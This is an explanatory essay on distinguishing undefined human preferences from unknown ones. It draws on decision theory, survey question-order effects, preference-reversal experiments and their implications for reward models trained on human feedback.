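# Telling undefined human preferences apart from unknown ones

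## The problem: one set of answers, several explanations

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, whether or not anyone has observed it. An observer may be unable to predict what a person wants for either of two reasons. The preference may be unknown, meaning that it exists but the observer has not learned it, or it may be undefined, meaning that the person has no settled ranking of the options and there is nothing yet to learn. Economists, psychologists and survey researchers have worked on this distinction for decades. It now also matters in practice to developers of AI systems, who train their models on large numbers of human judgments and usually assume that a preference lies behind each one.

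A restaurant offers a simple example of each kind. One customer's favourite dish is the mushroom risotto. Her preference is unknown to the new waiter, but he can learn it by asking her or by watching what she orders over a few visits. He then asks another customer whether he would like the turbot or the brill. This man has never eaten either fish or thought about which he would rather have, but he will probably name one because the waiter is waiting for an answer. The waiter writes down "risotto" and "brill" in the same way, so the cooks cannot tell from the two slips that only one of them records a preference.

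### Preference, indifference and incomparability

The usual formal treatment, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), starts from a single relation. A ≽ B means that a person finds A at least as good as B. Three further relations follow from it:

- Preference, A ≻ B: the person ranks A above B. A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not.
- Indifference, A ∼ B: the person ranks the two as exactly equal. A ≽ B and B ≽ A both hold.
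- Incomparability, A ∥ B: the person neither prefers one option nor ranks the two as equal. Neither A ≽ B nor B ≽ A holds.

Economists commonly assume that a person's preferences are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if the person can rank every pair of options, so that for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, and no two options are incomparable. Preferences are transitive if A ≽ C whenever A ≽ B and B ≽ C. For example, a diner with transitive preferences who likes risotto at least as much as turbot, and turbot at least as much as soup, likes risotto at least as much as soup.

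Indifference and incomparability look alike from outside, because in both cases the person may shrug. A small improvement to one option can distinguish them. Suppose a diner ranks the turbot and the brill equally, and the restaurant adds a free glass of wine to the turbot. If the diner likes wine, transitivity requires them to prefer turbot with wine to brill. A diner who finds the two fish incomparable can prefer turbot with wine to turbot without it, yet still be unable to rank turbot with wine against brill. Danan (2005), in *Dissertation Abstract*, used a similar small improvement in an experiment where people could postpone a choice. To rule out indifference between choosing now and choosing later, the experimenters checked whether people would still wait when choosing immediately brought a small extra gain.

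Completeness is a strong assumption, and people often do without it in daily life. A person who must pick one of five objects and knows her favourite has no need to rank the other four. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts incomplete rankings by how they could become complete. Some can be completed in exactly one way, because the person already has a full ranking and would find it by reflection. Her missing preferences are unknown, even to her. Other rankings could be completed in several ways, with nothing settling beforehand which one, and some could not be completed at all. The encyclopedia's example of the last kind is a person who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids in Giza would be preferable to the extinction of the giant panda. In the last two cases the preference is undefined, although philosophers and economists disagree about what exactly it takes to lack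 a preference.

### How human feedback becomes a score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is training a model on people's judgments of its outputs. Lambert (2026) describes three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. Next they collect human judgments, typically by showing a person two responses to one prompt and asking which is better. They use these judgments to train a second model, called a reward model, to score responses by how much people would prefer them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses earn high scores.

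The most common kind of reward model uses the Bradley-Terry formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, the probability that a person chooses A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

Equal scores give A a 0.5 probability of being chosen. A one-point lead for A raises this to about 0.73, and a two-point lead to about 0.88. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. During training, developers look for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If n people judge a single pair and k of them choose A, the best-fitting difference is log(k / (n − k)). This is about 1 when 73 out of 100 people choose A, and 0 when 50 do.

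Two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so a single score per response can express preference or indifference, but not incomparability. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) trace this limitation to the completeness assumption, which the formula takes from classical utility theory.

The reward model will also score any text. Suppose nobody has compared a poem about moss with a poem about lichen, and nobody has a view on which is better. The reward model might still score them 1.3 and 0.9. The formula converts the difference of 0.4 into a 60 percent chance that a person would choose moss. It would produce the same figure if thousands of people had firm opinions and 60 percent of them favoured moss. In the last step of RLHF, the language model would learn to write about moss.

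Christiano, Leike and colleagues, who first applied the method to modern neural networks, did allow other answers. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), they showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. People could pick a clip, call the two equally good, or say they couldn't compare them. The researchers counted "equally good" as half a vote for each clip and dropped the pairs that people couldn't compare. The reward model could still score the clips in those pairs, but its scores didn't show that a person had declined to rank them. Some later projects narrowed the choice. Lambert describes an eight-point scale that runs from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. The scale has no midpoint, so nobody can report a tie, and the developers then reduced each answer to A or B before training.

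Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that this procedure assumes that each person has a preference over the responses, that the task captures it, and that pooling the answers of people who disagree recovers the true signal. Researchers have already studied disagreement extensively, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the first question is whether there is a preference at all, since methods for combining preferences are of little use on answers that do not express any.

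### One hundred answers, split evenly

Suppose researchers show 100 people two responses, A and B, and ask each person once which is better. The only answers allowed are A and B. Fifty people choose A and fifty choose B. At least five explanations fit this result.

| State | What people think of A and B | Why half of them answer A |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Everyone ranks A and B as exactly equal | Either answer will do, so people pick at random |
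| Incomparability | Nobody has a ranking of the two | People have to answer, so they pick arbitrarily |
| Two camps | Half firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B | People report what they prefer |
| Careless answers | Everyone has a real preference, perhaps the same one | People click without reading |
| Unrecorded feature | The answer depends on something missing from the data | The feature favoured A for half of the people |

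The Bradley-Terry formula gives a score difference of zero in every row. That describes indifferent people reasonably well. It describes the two camps poorly, because nobody in them thinks the responses are equally good, and it doesn't describe people who find the responses incomparable.

Occasional careless mistakes do not produce an even split by themselves. Let q be the share of people who prefer A, and let e be the probability that a person gives the wrong answer. The expected share of A answers is q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e, which equals one half only if q or e is one half. If everybody prefers A and errs one time in five, about 80 of the 100 will still answer A. For a unanimous preference to produce an even split, people must be answering almost at random. They need not be answering completely at random, because the sample is small. With an error rate of 45 percent, about 5 percent of samples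 of 100 people split exactly 50-50, compared with 8 percent when everyone tosses a coin.

That may sound like an improbable amount of carelessness, but people can miss a difference without being lazy. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, separates comparisons that are hard because the options are close in value from comparisons that are hard because the relevant difference is hidden. A fluent response may contain an error that takes twenty minutes to find, and evaluators rarely have twenty minutes. Xing writes the log-odds of choosing A, which are zero at a 50-50 split, as

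η + βΔ.

Here Δ is the difference in value that the person would see after full consideration, β is the attention the person gives it, and η is a lean toward one option for some other reason, such as its length or its position on the screen. When there is no lean, the sum βΔ + η is zero if Δ is zero, or if attention is zero, however large Δ is. A lean can also cancel a real difference. For example, the sum is zero if A is better by two points, attention is one half, and the lean is one point toward B. Xing proves that for any assumed set of values, some combination of attention and lean reproduces the observed choices exactly.

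*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but is not an input to the reward model. In its hypothetical example, a company trains a chatbot for college applicants on feedback from its customers. Most of them come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Income is not an input to the reward model, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which hurts the applicants who rely on it.

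Their formula gives each value of the hidden context z a score of 1 if A has the higher utility, 0 if B does, and one half if they are equal. The probability of an A answer is the average of these scores over all values of z. If z is the identity of the person answering, the formula describes two camps. If z is a random slip of judgment, it describes careless answers. If every score is one half, it describes indifference. The formula can't represent incomparability as a separate case, because it gives each option a definite utility once z is fixed.

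An unrecorded feature can affect people's answers whether or not they have preferences. If the feature is income, each applicant may have a firm view. But if it is the order of the two responses on the screen, and people choose whichever comes first, they probably had no view of A and B to begin with.

The 100 answers cannot separate the five states. Suppose the researchers draw each person at random from a large population, careless people are equally likely to answer A or B, and the unrecorded feature varies from person to person like a fair coin toss. Then in every state each answer is A with probability one half, independently of the others, so any particular sequence of 100 answers has probability (1/2)^100 under all five. A researcher who thought the states equally likely before the survey should still think so after it, and a million more answers of the same kind would not help. An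 uneven split is also ambiguous. If 70 people choose A, there may be 70 firm supporters of A and 30 of B, or 100 people who each lean slightly toward A and might have answered differently an hour later.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves more generally that anonymous A-or-B answers identify the overall direction of preference, but that no finite number of them can identify further distinctions about what lies behind a disagreement. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reviews a related result that, where people differ, choices between pairs cannot identify how their preferences vary. To do that, researchers need rankings of three or more responses.

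This obstacle exists even with one person. Danan notes that when an undecided person has to choose, a person with complete preferences could have made the same choice. A single choice therefore cannot reveal indecision. A pattern of choices may reveal more, and Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, show that an observer may be able to tell indifference from indecisiveness by a person's choice behaviour. That requires more than one answer per person, which feedback datasets often lack. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) reports that one dataset from January 2024 had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three votes each on average.

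Forcing people to choose can also distort decisions based on their answers. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, imagines a community of three people who must choose between planting trees and building a playground. Anna prefers the trees, while Basel and Cora are indifferent. If each has to name one project, Basel and Cora may both happen to name the playground, which then wins two to one. Anna is worse off than if the trees had won, and nobody is better off. If people may name both projects, the trees win. Gerasimou also ran a laboratory experiment in which 138 people chose among pairs of gift cards and could select more than one option. When the screen showed two options, they selected both about 16 percent of the time. Gerasimou interprets this as indifference, on the assumption that people can rank everything, but someone who had no ranking of the two might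 also have selected both.

### Why the difference matters

An observer who faces an unknown preference should usually ask more questions. The waiter learns about the risotto after one conversation. Inattentive people have to be asked more questions, but the increase is predictable. Xing shows that identifying the better of two options takes on the order of 1/(β²δ²) answers, where β is people's attention and δ is the true difference between the options, so halving attention quadruples the number required. Better explanations or more time per question reduce that number.

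When a preference is undefined, asking more questions does not reveal one, because each answer depends on incidental circumstances. If someone asks the man to choose between turbot and brill on ten evenings, he may choose each fish five times. An observer who mistakes this variation for noise around a hidden preference will keep asking.

The questions may also create the preference. Suppose the man picks the brill, enjoys it, and orders it on every later visit. He might have become just as loyal to the turbot if the waiter had mentioned it last, but because the waiter's notes now predict his order perfectly, it would be easy to conclude that he had preferred brill all along. Ghafouri and colleagues see the same risk in AI training, where the questions partly form the values that developers hope to measure. This isn't always harmful, since people acquire many of their tastes by trying things.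 But whoever words the question has some influence over the answer, and a developer who believes the preference already existed will not notice that influence.

Developers can also make the opposite mistake by attributing every even split to missing preferences. They would then overlook the two camps, whose members know exactly what they want, and the hidden errors that people would mind a great deal if someone pointed them out.

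The first step in telling these cases apart is to decide what counts as having no preference. The next steps are to collect answers that could show a missing preference and to check the feedback data that developers already hold. The last steps are to train a model to report when a preference is missing, test whether its reports are right, and decide what to do with them.

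## Deciding what counts as having no preference

In 1948, pollsters asked a sample of Americans whether the United States should let in communist reporters to gather news for their home countries, and 37 percent said yes. They asked another group the same question, but only after asking whether a communist country like Russia should admit American reporters. In that group, 73 percent said yes to letting in the communist reporters. *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (Stark, Silber and colleagues, 2018) traces the figures to a study that Hyman and Sheatsley published in 1950.

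Each person answered the questions in only one order, but if the two groups were otherwise alike, many people's answers must have depended on the order. On the simplest reading, 37 percent would have said yes either way, 27 percent would have said no either way, and 36 percent would have said yes only after thinking about American reporters in Russia. The share whose answers depended on the order could be larger, because the order may also have pushed some people in the opposite direction and hidden part of the shift. What did the people whose answers depended on the order think about communist reporters?

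A sense of fairness probably explains most of the shift. Someone who has just said that Russia should admit American reporters may notice that Russian reporters deserve the same treatment. The survey researchers Schuman and Ludwig described a similar pattern in a 1947 survey about political donations. When the question about businesses came first, 14 percent of people thought businesses should be free to contribute to campaigns. When it followed the same question about labour unions, 24 percent did. Stark and colleagues repeated the donations experiment between 2013 and 2015 and found the same shift toward businesses, of about four to six points, in the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Education made no difference to the size of the shift, so the shift does not seem to come only from people who find such questions difficult.

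Schuman and Presser repeated the reporter experiment in 1980 and found a smaller effect. Smith later reanalysed their data in *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects*. Smith's counts imply that about 57 percent of people would admit communist reporters when that question came first, and about 76 percent when it came second. Among people who would bar communist reporters, 40 percent wanted Russia to admit American reporters when asked about the Americans first, but only 22 percent did when asked about them second. This comparison is rough, because the order also changed which people refused. Nearly everyone who would admit communist reporters supported admitting American reporters in either order.

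We can know why the answers moved without knowing which answer was right. Perhaps people who believe in fair treatment forgot about it when the communist question came first, and 73 percent is closer to their real view. Perhaps they wanted to keep communists out and said yes only to avoid looking inconsistent, in which case 37 percent is closer. Or perhaps they had no view for either answer to match. Researchers have four main explanations for answers like these, which differ in what they imply a person will say if asked again, if asked in equivalent words, or after informed reflection.

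| Account | Asking again | Asking in equivalent words | Asking after informed reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A preference exists, with errors around it | Answers scatter around one position | Wording matters less as people gain experience | Answers move toward the preference that was already there |
| People construct preferences when asked | Answers may repeat if the circumstances do | Answers shift in systematic ways | Answers may settle, but where they settle can depend on the route |
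| People sample from conflicting considerations | Answers vary around a stable average | Answers shift toward whatever the wording brings to mind, mostly among ambivalent people | Answers vary less, unless the person is evenly divided |
| Preferences are real but incomplete | Answers are steady for ranked pairs and may be arbitrary for the rest | Wording can tip the unranked pairs | Some pairs remain unranked even when the person knows all the facts |

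### A preference with errors around it

Many economists would assume that each of these people had a view, and that one of the question orders led some of them to misreport it. In his discovered preference hypothesis (1996), the economist Charles Plott adds that people may need time to find out what they prefer. Their first choices in an unfamiliar situation are impulsive and partly random. With practice, feedback and a reason to care about the result, they come closer to a consistent set of preferences. On this view, the diner who has never eaten turbot or brill could learn over several dinners which he prefers, and his early orders would count as mistakes.

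Some economists go further and try to work out what a person would have chosen with full attention, knowledge and self-control. They treat the result as the person's true preference, a procedure known as preference purification. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object that it assumes each person contains a perfectly rational agent whose wishes do not depend on the setting. Suppose a customer takes cake when the cake is at the front of the counter, and fruit when the fruit is. She may have reasoned without making a mistake both times, and wanted the cake more when it was in front of her. If so, her wishes would still differ between the two settings after any correction for errors in reasoning.

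Opinion surveys give little help in deciding which answers are errors. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, contrast them with surveys about facts. Researchers can check whether people exaggerate how often they vote by comparing their answers with official returns. They have no such record of what a person thinks about communist reporters, so they can only compare answers to different versions of the question. If the answers differ, researchers can tell that something in the questioning affected them, but not which version was accurate.

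Some evidence supports the account. When researchers interview the same people several times, each person's answers tend to vary around a stable average, as they would if the person had a fixed attitude. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, accept this finding but object that error makes up half or more of the variation in answers to typical attitude questions, and that nobody has explained what this error consists of.

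### Preferences that people make when asked

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often have no existing ranking when someone asks for one, so they construct it from whatever the question makes prominent. Different ways of asking can therefore produce opposite rankings, as in preference reversals, where a person chooses one option but puts a higher value on the other.

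Payne, Bettman and Johnson, who study consumer decisions, explain how this can happen without carelessness. People know several methods of choosing and use one that suits the time and effort they can spare. A shopper choosing between two phones might weigh price against battery life and camera quality. With thirty phones, she might first rule out everything above a certain price. The two methods can lead to different phones, and neither necessarily reveals what she wanted when she walked in.

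A person who constructs an answer may construct the same one again if the wording and circumstances stay the same, so repeating a question word for word is a weak test of whether the answer was constructed. Changing the wording is a better test. Cailloux and Destercke (2017) explain why in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*. If people waver from one day to the next, a researcher can still describe them as having complete preferences and making occasional random errors. That description fits less well when answers shift predictably with a change that should not matter. In one experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, two groups chose between the same two programmes for an epidemic that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read about lives saved and the other about deaths, and their choices differed as the researchers expected.

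Slovic's thesis allows for firm preferences about familiar things, such as the first diner's love of risotto. He and Plott disagree about what happens as a person becomes familiar with something. Plott's description seems better if the second diner would have settled on the same fish whichever he tried first, while Slovic's seems better if his first dinner determined which fish he settled on.

### A mixture of conflicting considerations

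In Zaller and Feldman's more detailed account, people construct an answer from considerations, which are reasons for favouring one side of an issue over the other. In their model, most people hold considerations on both sides of most issues. When an interviewer asks a question, a few of these come to mind, partly by chance, though recently used ones are more likely to appear. The person then averages those few and answers accordingly.

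In their example, 80 percent of a person's considerations favour one side. If she thinks of only one each time, she will take that side 80 percent of the time, and her answers on two occasions will agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If she thinks of five and follows the majority, she will take that side about 94 percent of the time, and two answers will agree about 89 percent of the time. If her considerations are evenly divided, thinking harder does not make her answers more consistent. Two answers will agree only half the time, whatever odd number of considerations she has in mind.

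The person who thinks of one consideration at a time gives the same pattern of answers as someone with a fixed attitude who misreports it one time in five, so asking the question repeatedly cannot by itself distinguish this account from the first. To find out what people were thinking about, Zaller and Feldman used telephone interviews from the National Election Studies, a long-running American survey project. Interviewers asked 457 people in May 1987, and 360 in a second round in June, about government job guarantees, public services and aid to Black Americans. Half of the people answered each question and then immediately described what had gone through their minds. The other half had to discuss the question's key phrases before answering.

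Across the two rounds, 36 to 48 percent of the people who explained themselves afterwards showed some ambivalence, depending on the issue. Among those who had to stop and think first, about 75 percent did. The remarks also helped predict how stable the answers would be. People whose remarks all favoured the same side had a 73 to 96 percent chance of giving the same answer in both rounds. For people whose remarks balanced exactly, the chance was 50 to 63 percent, although each of these groups contained only 7 to 16 people.

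In May, one teacher strongly favoured more government spending because schools were in crisis. In June, the same teacher wanted cuts because government had become too big, and did not mention schools. Neither interview alone showed any conflict. This pattern was common, and the balance of a person's remarks within a single interview hardly predicted whether their answer would change. People who later contradicted themselves often did not know they were undecided.

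The model also explains the reporter survey. A question about American reporters in Russia brings fairness to mind, and people who have reasons on both sides then lean toward yes. The question should have little effect on people whose reasons all favor the same answer. Zaller and Feldman cite an experiment by Tourangeau and colleagues that supports this. Earlier questions changed the results by 19 percentage points on average among people who had mixed feelings about an issue and thought it important, but did not change other people's answers.

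But having reasons on both sides does not prove that someone lacks a preference. A person can see the attractions of turbot and still firmly prefer brill. One man opposed job guarantees in both interviews, although in May he also spoke about society's duty to help the needy. People may also choose their reasons to fit an answer they have already given. The correlation between remarks and answers was about 0.7 when people made the remarks after answering and about 0.4 when they made them before. Zaller and Feldman attribute much of this gap to mistakes in classifying the remarks, but some of it could be rationalisation.

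### Real preferences with gaps

On the last account, unlike the others, a person may know her own mind perfectly well and still have no ranking of two options. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, uses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student who must either join the Free French forces to fight the Nazis or stay at home with his elderly mother. Wang argues that the choice would remain hard even if the student could predict exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how much his mother would suffer. Those facts would not determine how to weigh his contribution against her suffering.

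Economists and philosophers have described such gaps in different ways. Robert Aumann (1962) showed that much of utility theory still holds without the completeness axiom, which he considered perhaps its most questionable assumption. A single utility function can still give preferred options higher numbers, but it will also give different numbers to options the person has not ranked, much as a reward model scores two poems that nobody has compared. Joseph Raz calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. Ruth Chang argues that some of these options are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. For example, Mozart and Michelangelo may be comparable in creativity even though neither was more creative and they were not exactly equal.

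Hájek and Rabinowicz, whose model Wang adopts, explain the gaps by supposing that a person may have several permissible rankings at once. They compare these rankings to jurors inside the person's head. If some jurors may reasonably rank A above B and others B above A, the person as a whole has no ranking of the two.

The same idea has a standard mathematical form, called a multi-utility representation. Instead of one utility function, the person has a set of them, U:

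A ≻ B if and only if u(A) > u(B) for every u in U.

If every function gives A and B the same number, the person is indifferent between them. If some functions give A a higher number and others give B a higher number, the options are incomparable. With only one function in the set, preferences are complete again.

Wang gives the example of choosing between a holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, and one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture. Suppose a traveller gives Lisbon 8 points for cost and 5 for architecture, and Barcelona 5 and 9. If cost has weight w and architecture has weight 1 − w, Lisbon's total is 5 + 3w and Barcelona's is 9 − 4w. Lisbon scores higher when w is above 4/7, or about 0.57. A traveller who finds every weight from 0.5 to 0.7 reasonable therefore has no ranking of the two cities. But she prefers Lisbon to a city with 7 points for cost and 4 for architecture, because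 Lisbon scores higher at every weight.

An observer can use the same formula for a different purpose. Cailloux and Destercke describe methods that start with all the rankings a person might have and discard those that conflict with what she has said so far. The observer concludes that she prefers A to B only if every remaining ranking puts A above B. Here the set describes the observer's ignorance, and she may have one complete ranking that the observer hasn't yet identified. Further answers should then narrow the set until the remaining rankings all order A and B the same way. If the set instead describes the person's own divided view, no number of questions will produce that agreement unless the questioning changes her mind.

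### Underdefined values and hidden answers

In *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong concludes from the reporter survey that it is the wrong question to ask for the "real" values of people whose views are weak. The essay gives the lower figure as 36 percent and dates the survey to 1950, the year it was published. It adds that support for American reporters in Russia was 66 percent when that question came second and 90 percent when it came first. Armstrong accepts that some people had firm views about press freedom or national security, but he suggests that most had weak versions of both and that the first question brought one of them to mind.

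Armstrong thinks people's views are easiest to change on issues they have thought least about, and that their views on political questions of the distant future are even less settled. The worry is that a powerful AI system instructed to satisfy human values could influence what those values become. Armstrong also argues that no neutral procedure can fill the gaps in people's preferences, because someone has to choose among several reasonable ways of filling them.

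Epistemicists reject the idea of a gap and hold that a hard comparison has a correct answer, even if nobody knows it or could find it out. The view is more familiar from debates about vague words. An epistemicist about "heap" thinks a pile of sand becomes a heap at an exact number of grains, although no one can discover the number. In the student's case, the view implies that one of his options is better or that they are exactly equal, and that he finds the choice hard because he doesn't know which is true. Wang notes that only a minority of philosophers and decision theorists accept this view. Wang disagrees with them but does not try to refute them.

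Epistemicism is easier to believe about what is good for a person than about what the person prefers. Joining the army might be better for the student in ways he could never work out. It is harder to understand how he could already prefer joining if this preference had no effect on what he felt, said, chose or concluded after any amount of thought. An epistemicist can reply that small facts about his mind settle the ranking even though he cannot detect them. An observer could not detect such a preference either, so someone collecting answers would get the same data whether or not epistemicism is true.

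### What choices alone can show

Wang argues that incomparability cannot be clearly distinguished from equality or uncertainty "by focusing on choice behaviours alone". Someone who picks Lisbon may have preferred it from the start, found the cities incomparable and picked one arbitrarily, or been undecided until she thought it over and formed a preference. The recorded choice is "Lisbon" in all three cases. Offering the same choice repeatedly does not remove the difficulty, as the example of the 100 evenly split answers shows.

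This claim holds for a single choice and for logs of one pair at a time. It is too strong if it covers every pattern of choices that an experimenter could arrange. Wang's own criterion for incomparability relies on a small improvement to one option, such as adding a free glass of wine to the turbot, and an experimenter can offer that. Eliaz and Ok also show that choice behaviour can sometimes separate indifference from indecisiveness, which suggests that the broader claim is too strong.

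Uncertainty is harder to rule out. A small discount may also fail to change the mind of a traveller who does not know which city she would enjoy more. To tell her apart from someone whose options are incomparable, researchers have to give her the missing information. If she then makes a firm choice and keeps to it, she was probably uncertain about the facts. If she knows what both holidays would be like and still cannot rank them, incomparability becomes more likely. Sometimes researchers cannot supply the missing facts, and in those cases Wang's argument stands.

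Researchers can also ask people directly whether they have a preference. Wang doubts that this would work on a large scale, because most people have never had to distinguish incomparability from indifference or uncertainty, and a panel of experts who can do so would not represent the public. Zaller and Feldman's interviews also suggest that people often don't volunteer their ambivalence. Among people who had to stop and think, only about 28 to 37 percent said something like "that's a tough question" without prompting, far fewer than the 75 percent who showed some sign of ambivalence. The teacher would presumably have reported a clear preference in both months, so a confident report on one day is weak evidence of a settled preference. Still, a person who says she is torn gives information that her choice leaves out.

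Reflection can help by bringing more considerations to mind at once. Zaller and Feldman (1987), in *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, an earlier analysis of the same interviews, found that about 40 percent of people who had to stop and think gave conflicting evaluations within one interview, and about two-thirds did so across both interviews. They also acknowledge that pressing people to think critically in such interviews may create ambivalence. It may equally create a preference. Wang believes that people can deliberate their way from no preference to a real one without learning new facts, so a firm answer at the end does not show that the preference existed at the beginning.

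Researchers could test for this by giving people the same information in different orders. Suppose half of a group of undecided travellers first read about Lisbon's prices and the other half about Barcelona's buildings, then both read the rest. If the order doesn't affect their final choices, reflection may be uncovering a preference they already had. If each half tends to choose the city it read about first, reflection has probably helped create the preference.

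Researchers learn the most from repeated questions when something changes between them. Kalton and Schuman advise researchers to measure any important opinion with several questions that differ in form, wording and context. If the same people answer all of them, researchers can also distinguish two groups with firm, opposing opinions from a group of people who each waver.

### A working definition

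Cailloux and Destercke define preference in a way that researchers can test. A person prefers A to B if she feels drawn to A when she considers both, and if this holds over a reasonable period and despite irrelevant changes in context. A change is irrelevant if it leaves the descriptions of the two options the same. They conclude that experiments show people's preferences are incomplete by this standard.

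Their definition needs two additions for the purpose of telling undefined preferences from unknown ones. A tired person whose answers vary may have a preference that would emerge after a rest and an explanation, so the test should include reflection with the relevant facts. And stability comes in degrees. A person who gives the same answer nine times out of ten is not in the same position as one who gives it five times. This leads to a graded definition:

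*A preference is undefined to the extent that no answer survives equivalent wordings, repetition and informed reflection.*

An answer here means a ranking, which can be "A is better", "B is better" or "exactly equal". The options must include "exactly equal", because an indifferent person who has to name A or B will give answers that vary just as much as those of someone with no ranking. "I can't compare them" does not count as a ranking, even if the person says it every time.

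Suppose someone considers the same pair ten times over several weeks, in different but equivalent wordings, and then again after learning the relevant facts. The share of the most common answer is a rough measure of how defined the preference is. It is imprecise for one person, since someone choosing between A and B by coin toss would split 7 to 3 or wider about a third of the time. Combining the answers can also hide a pattern. If a person always picks A in one wording and B in another, the total can be five against five even though the wording fully predicts each answer. Researchers should look at each wording separately before combining the results.

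The 1948 survey doesn't show how undefined any particular person's view was, because nobody answered in both orders. To find out, the pollsters would have had to remind everyone of the case for fairness and the worry about communists, then repeat the question in each order some weeks later. If people whose answers had depended on the order now gave the same answer every time, their preference would count as defined from then on, but whether it had existed in 1948 would remain open.

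Supporters of the first account would object that the definition fails to separate having a preference from being able to report it. Plott could say that ten interviews are no substitute for living with the consequences of a choice, and that the answers might settle with more experience. An epistemicist would say that even permanent variation reveals only ignorance. Those who think people construct preferences would make the opposite objection, that an answer can survive every test because the first interview created it and the person has repeated it since. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden might add that a wish that depends on the setting can be genuine, like wanting cake when it is in front of you.

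Zaller and Feldman might object to calling someone's preference "undefined" when they care about both schools and taxes, since that person has conflicting opinions rather than none. Chang would deny that anything is missing when a person consistently judges two options to be on a par. Armstrong's argument applies to the test itself, because somebody has to decide which wordings are equivalent and which facts are relevant. For example, a person who thinks fairness between countries has nothing to do with communist reporters would regard a reminder about fairness as pressure, while others would regard the reminder as information.

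## Asking in two ways: preference reversals and what they prove

People can reasonably disagree about whether a reminder about fairness changes the question about communist reporters, but they are less likely to disagree that the option someone prefers should also be worth more to them. A researcher can therefore ask a person to choose between two options, ask separately what each is worth to them, and check whether the answers agree. A preference reversal occurs when the person chooses one option but values the other more highly.

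Psychologists and economists have run this comparison hundreds of times, mostly with gambles, because they can state the chances and prizes exactly.

### Choosing one bet and asking more for the other

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, paired bets that were worth about the same on average. One bet in each pair was safe and the other was a long shot. For example:

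- Safe bet: a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1, worth $3.95 on average.
- Long shot: a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2, worth $3.94 on average.

In the first experiment, 173 students chose the bet they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket to play each one, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. These were the results for six pairs, as shares of all answers:

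| | Asked more for the safe bet | Asked more for the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

The students chose the safe bet about half the time but asked more for it only 12 percent of the time. Among the 173 students, 127 asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal was rare, and 83 percent of the students never made it.

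Lichtenstein and Slovic had predicted this pattern. They thought people naming a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward, usually by too little. A safe bet needs only a small adjustment, so its price comes out about right. A long shot needs a large one, and the students priced long shots an average of $3.56 above what the bets were worth. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point.

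A second experiment supported this explanation. In it, 66 students judged 49 pairs and named the highest price they would pay to play each bet. Buying prices were lower than selling prices had been, and reversals were less common. When the long shot's prize was larger relative to the safe bet's, more students offered a higher price for the long shot (a correlation of 0.55), but the relative size of the prizes had almost no relation to their choices (−0.03). Possible losses affected choices but not prices. This is hard to explain if both answers come from a single ranking, because anything that makes a bet more attractive should then affect both.

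In their third experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic tried to rule out carelessness. They gave 14 students long individual instructions, played the bets on a roulette wheel and paid out the winnings. After a student named a selling price for a bet, the wheel also produced an offer. If the offer was at least as high as the price, the experimenter bought the bet for the amount offered. Otherwise the student played it. Under this rule the best price to name is what the bet is worth to you, because a higher price could lose you a good sale and a lower one could mean selling for too little. Each student chose and priced everything three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their first two answers before they gave the last. Six students still reversed every time they chose the safe bet, and five did so sometimes.

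In an interview transcript that Lichtenstein and Slovic released, a student chose a safe bet over a long shot all three times he was asked. Yet he priced the safe bet at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. An experimenter could take 150 points from him each round by selling him the long shot for 550, swapping it for the safe bet he prefers, and buying that back for 400.

The experimenter explained this kind of trap to some of the students. Of the 11 interviewed, six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after hearing about the trap, and two refused to change anything. One student said that his view of the long shot shifted when he priced it alone "because it wasn't being compared with something." Nine of the 11 therefore changed at least one answer on reflection. But the interviewer was pressing them to be consistent, so their new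 answers may have been no closer to a preference they already held.

### Attempts to make the reversals go away

Economists had good reason to doubt these results, since most of their theories assume that a person's choices and the prices they give come from the same preferences. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, David Grether and Charles Plott (1979) tried to remove the effect with financial incentives and tighter controls. The reversals remained, and on the usual measure they were more frequent when money was at stake. Plott later proposed that people discover their preferences through practice.

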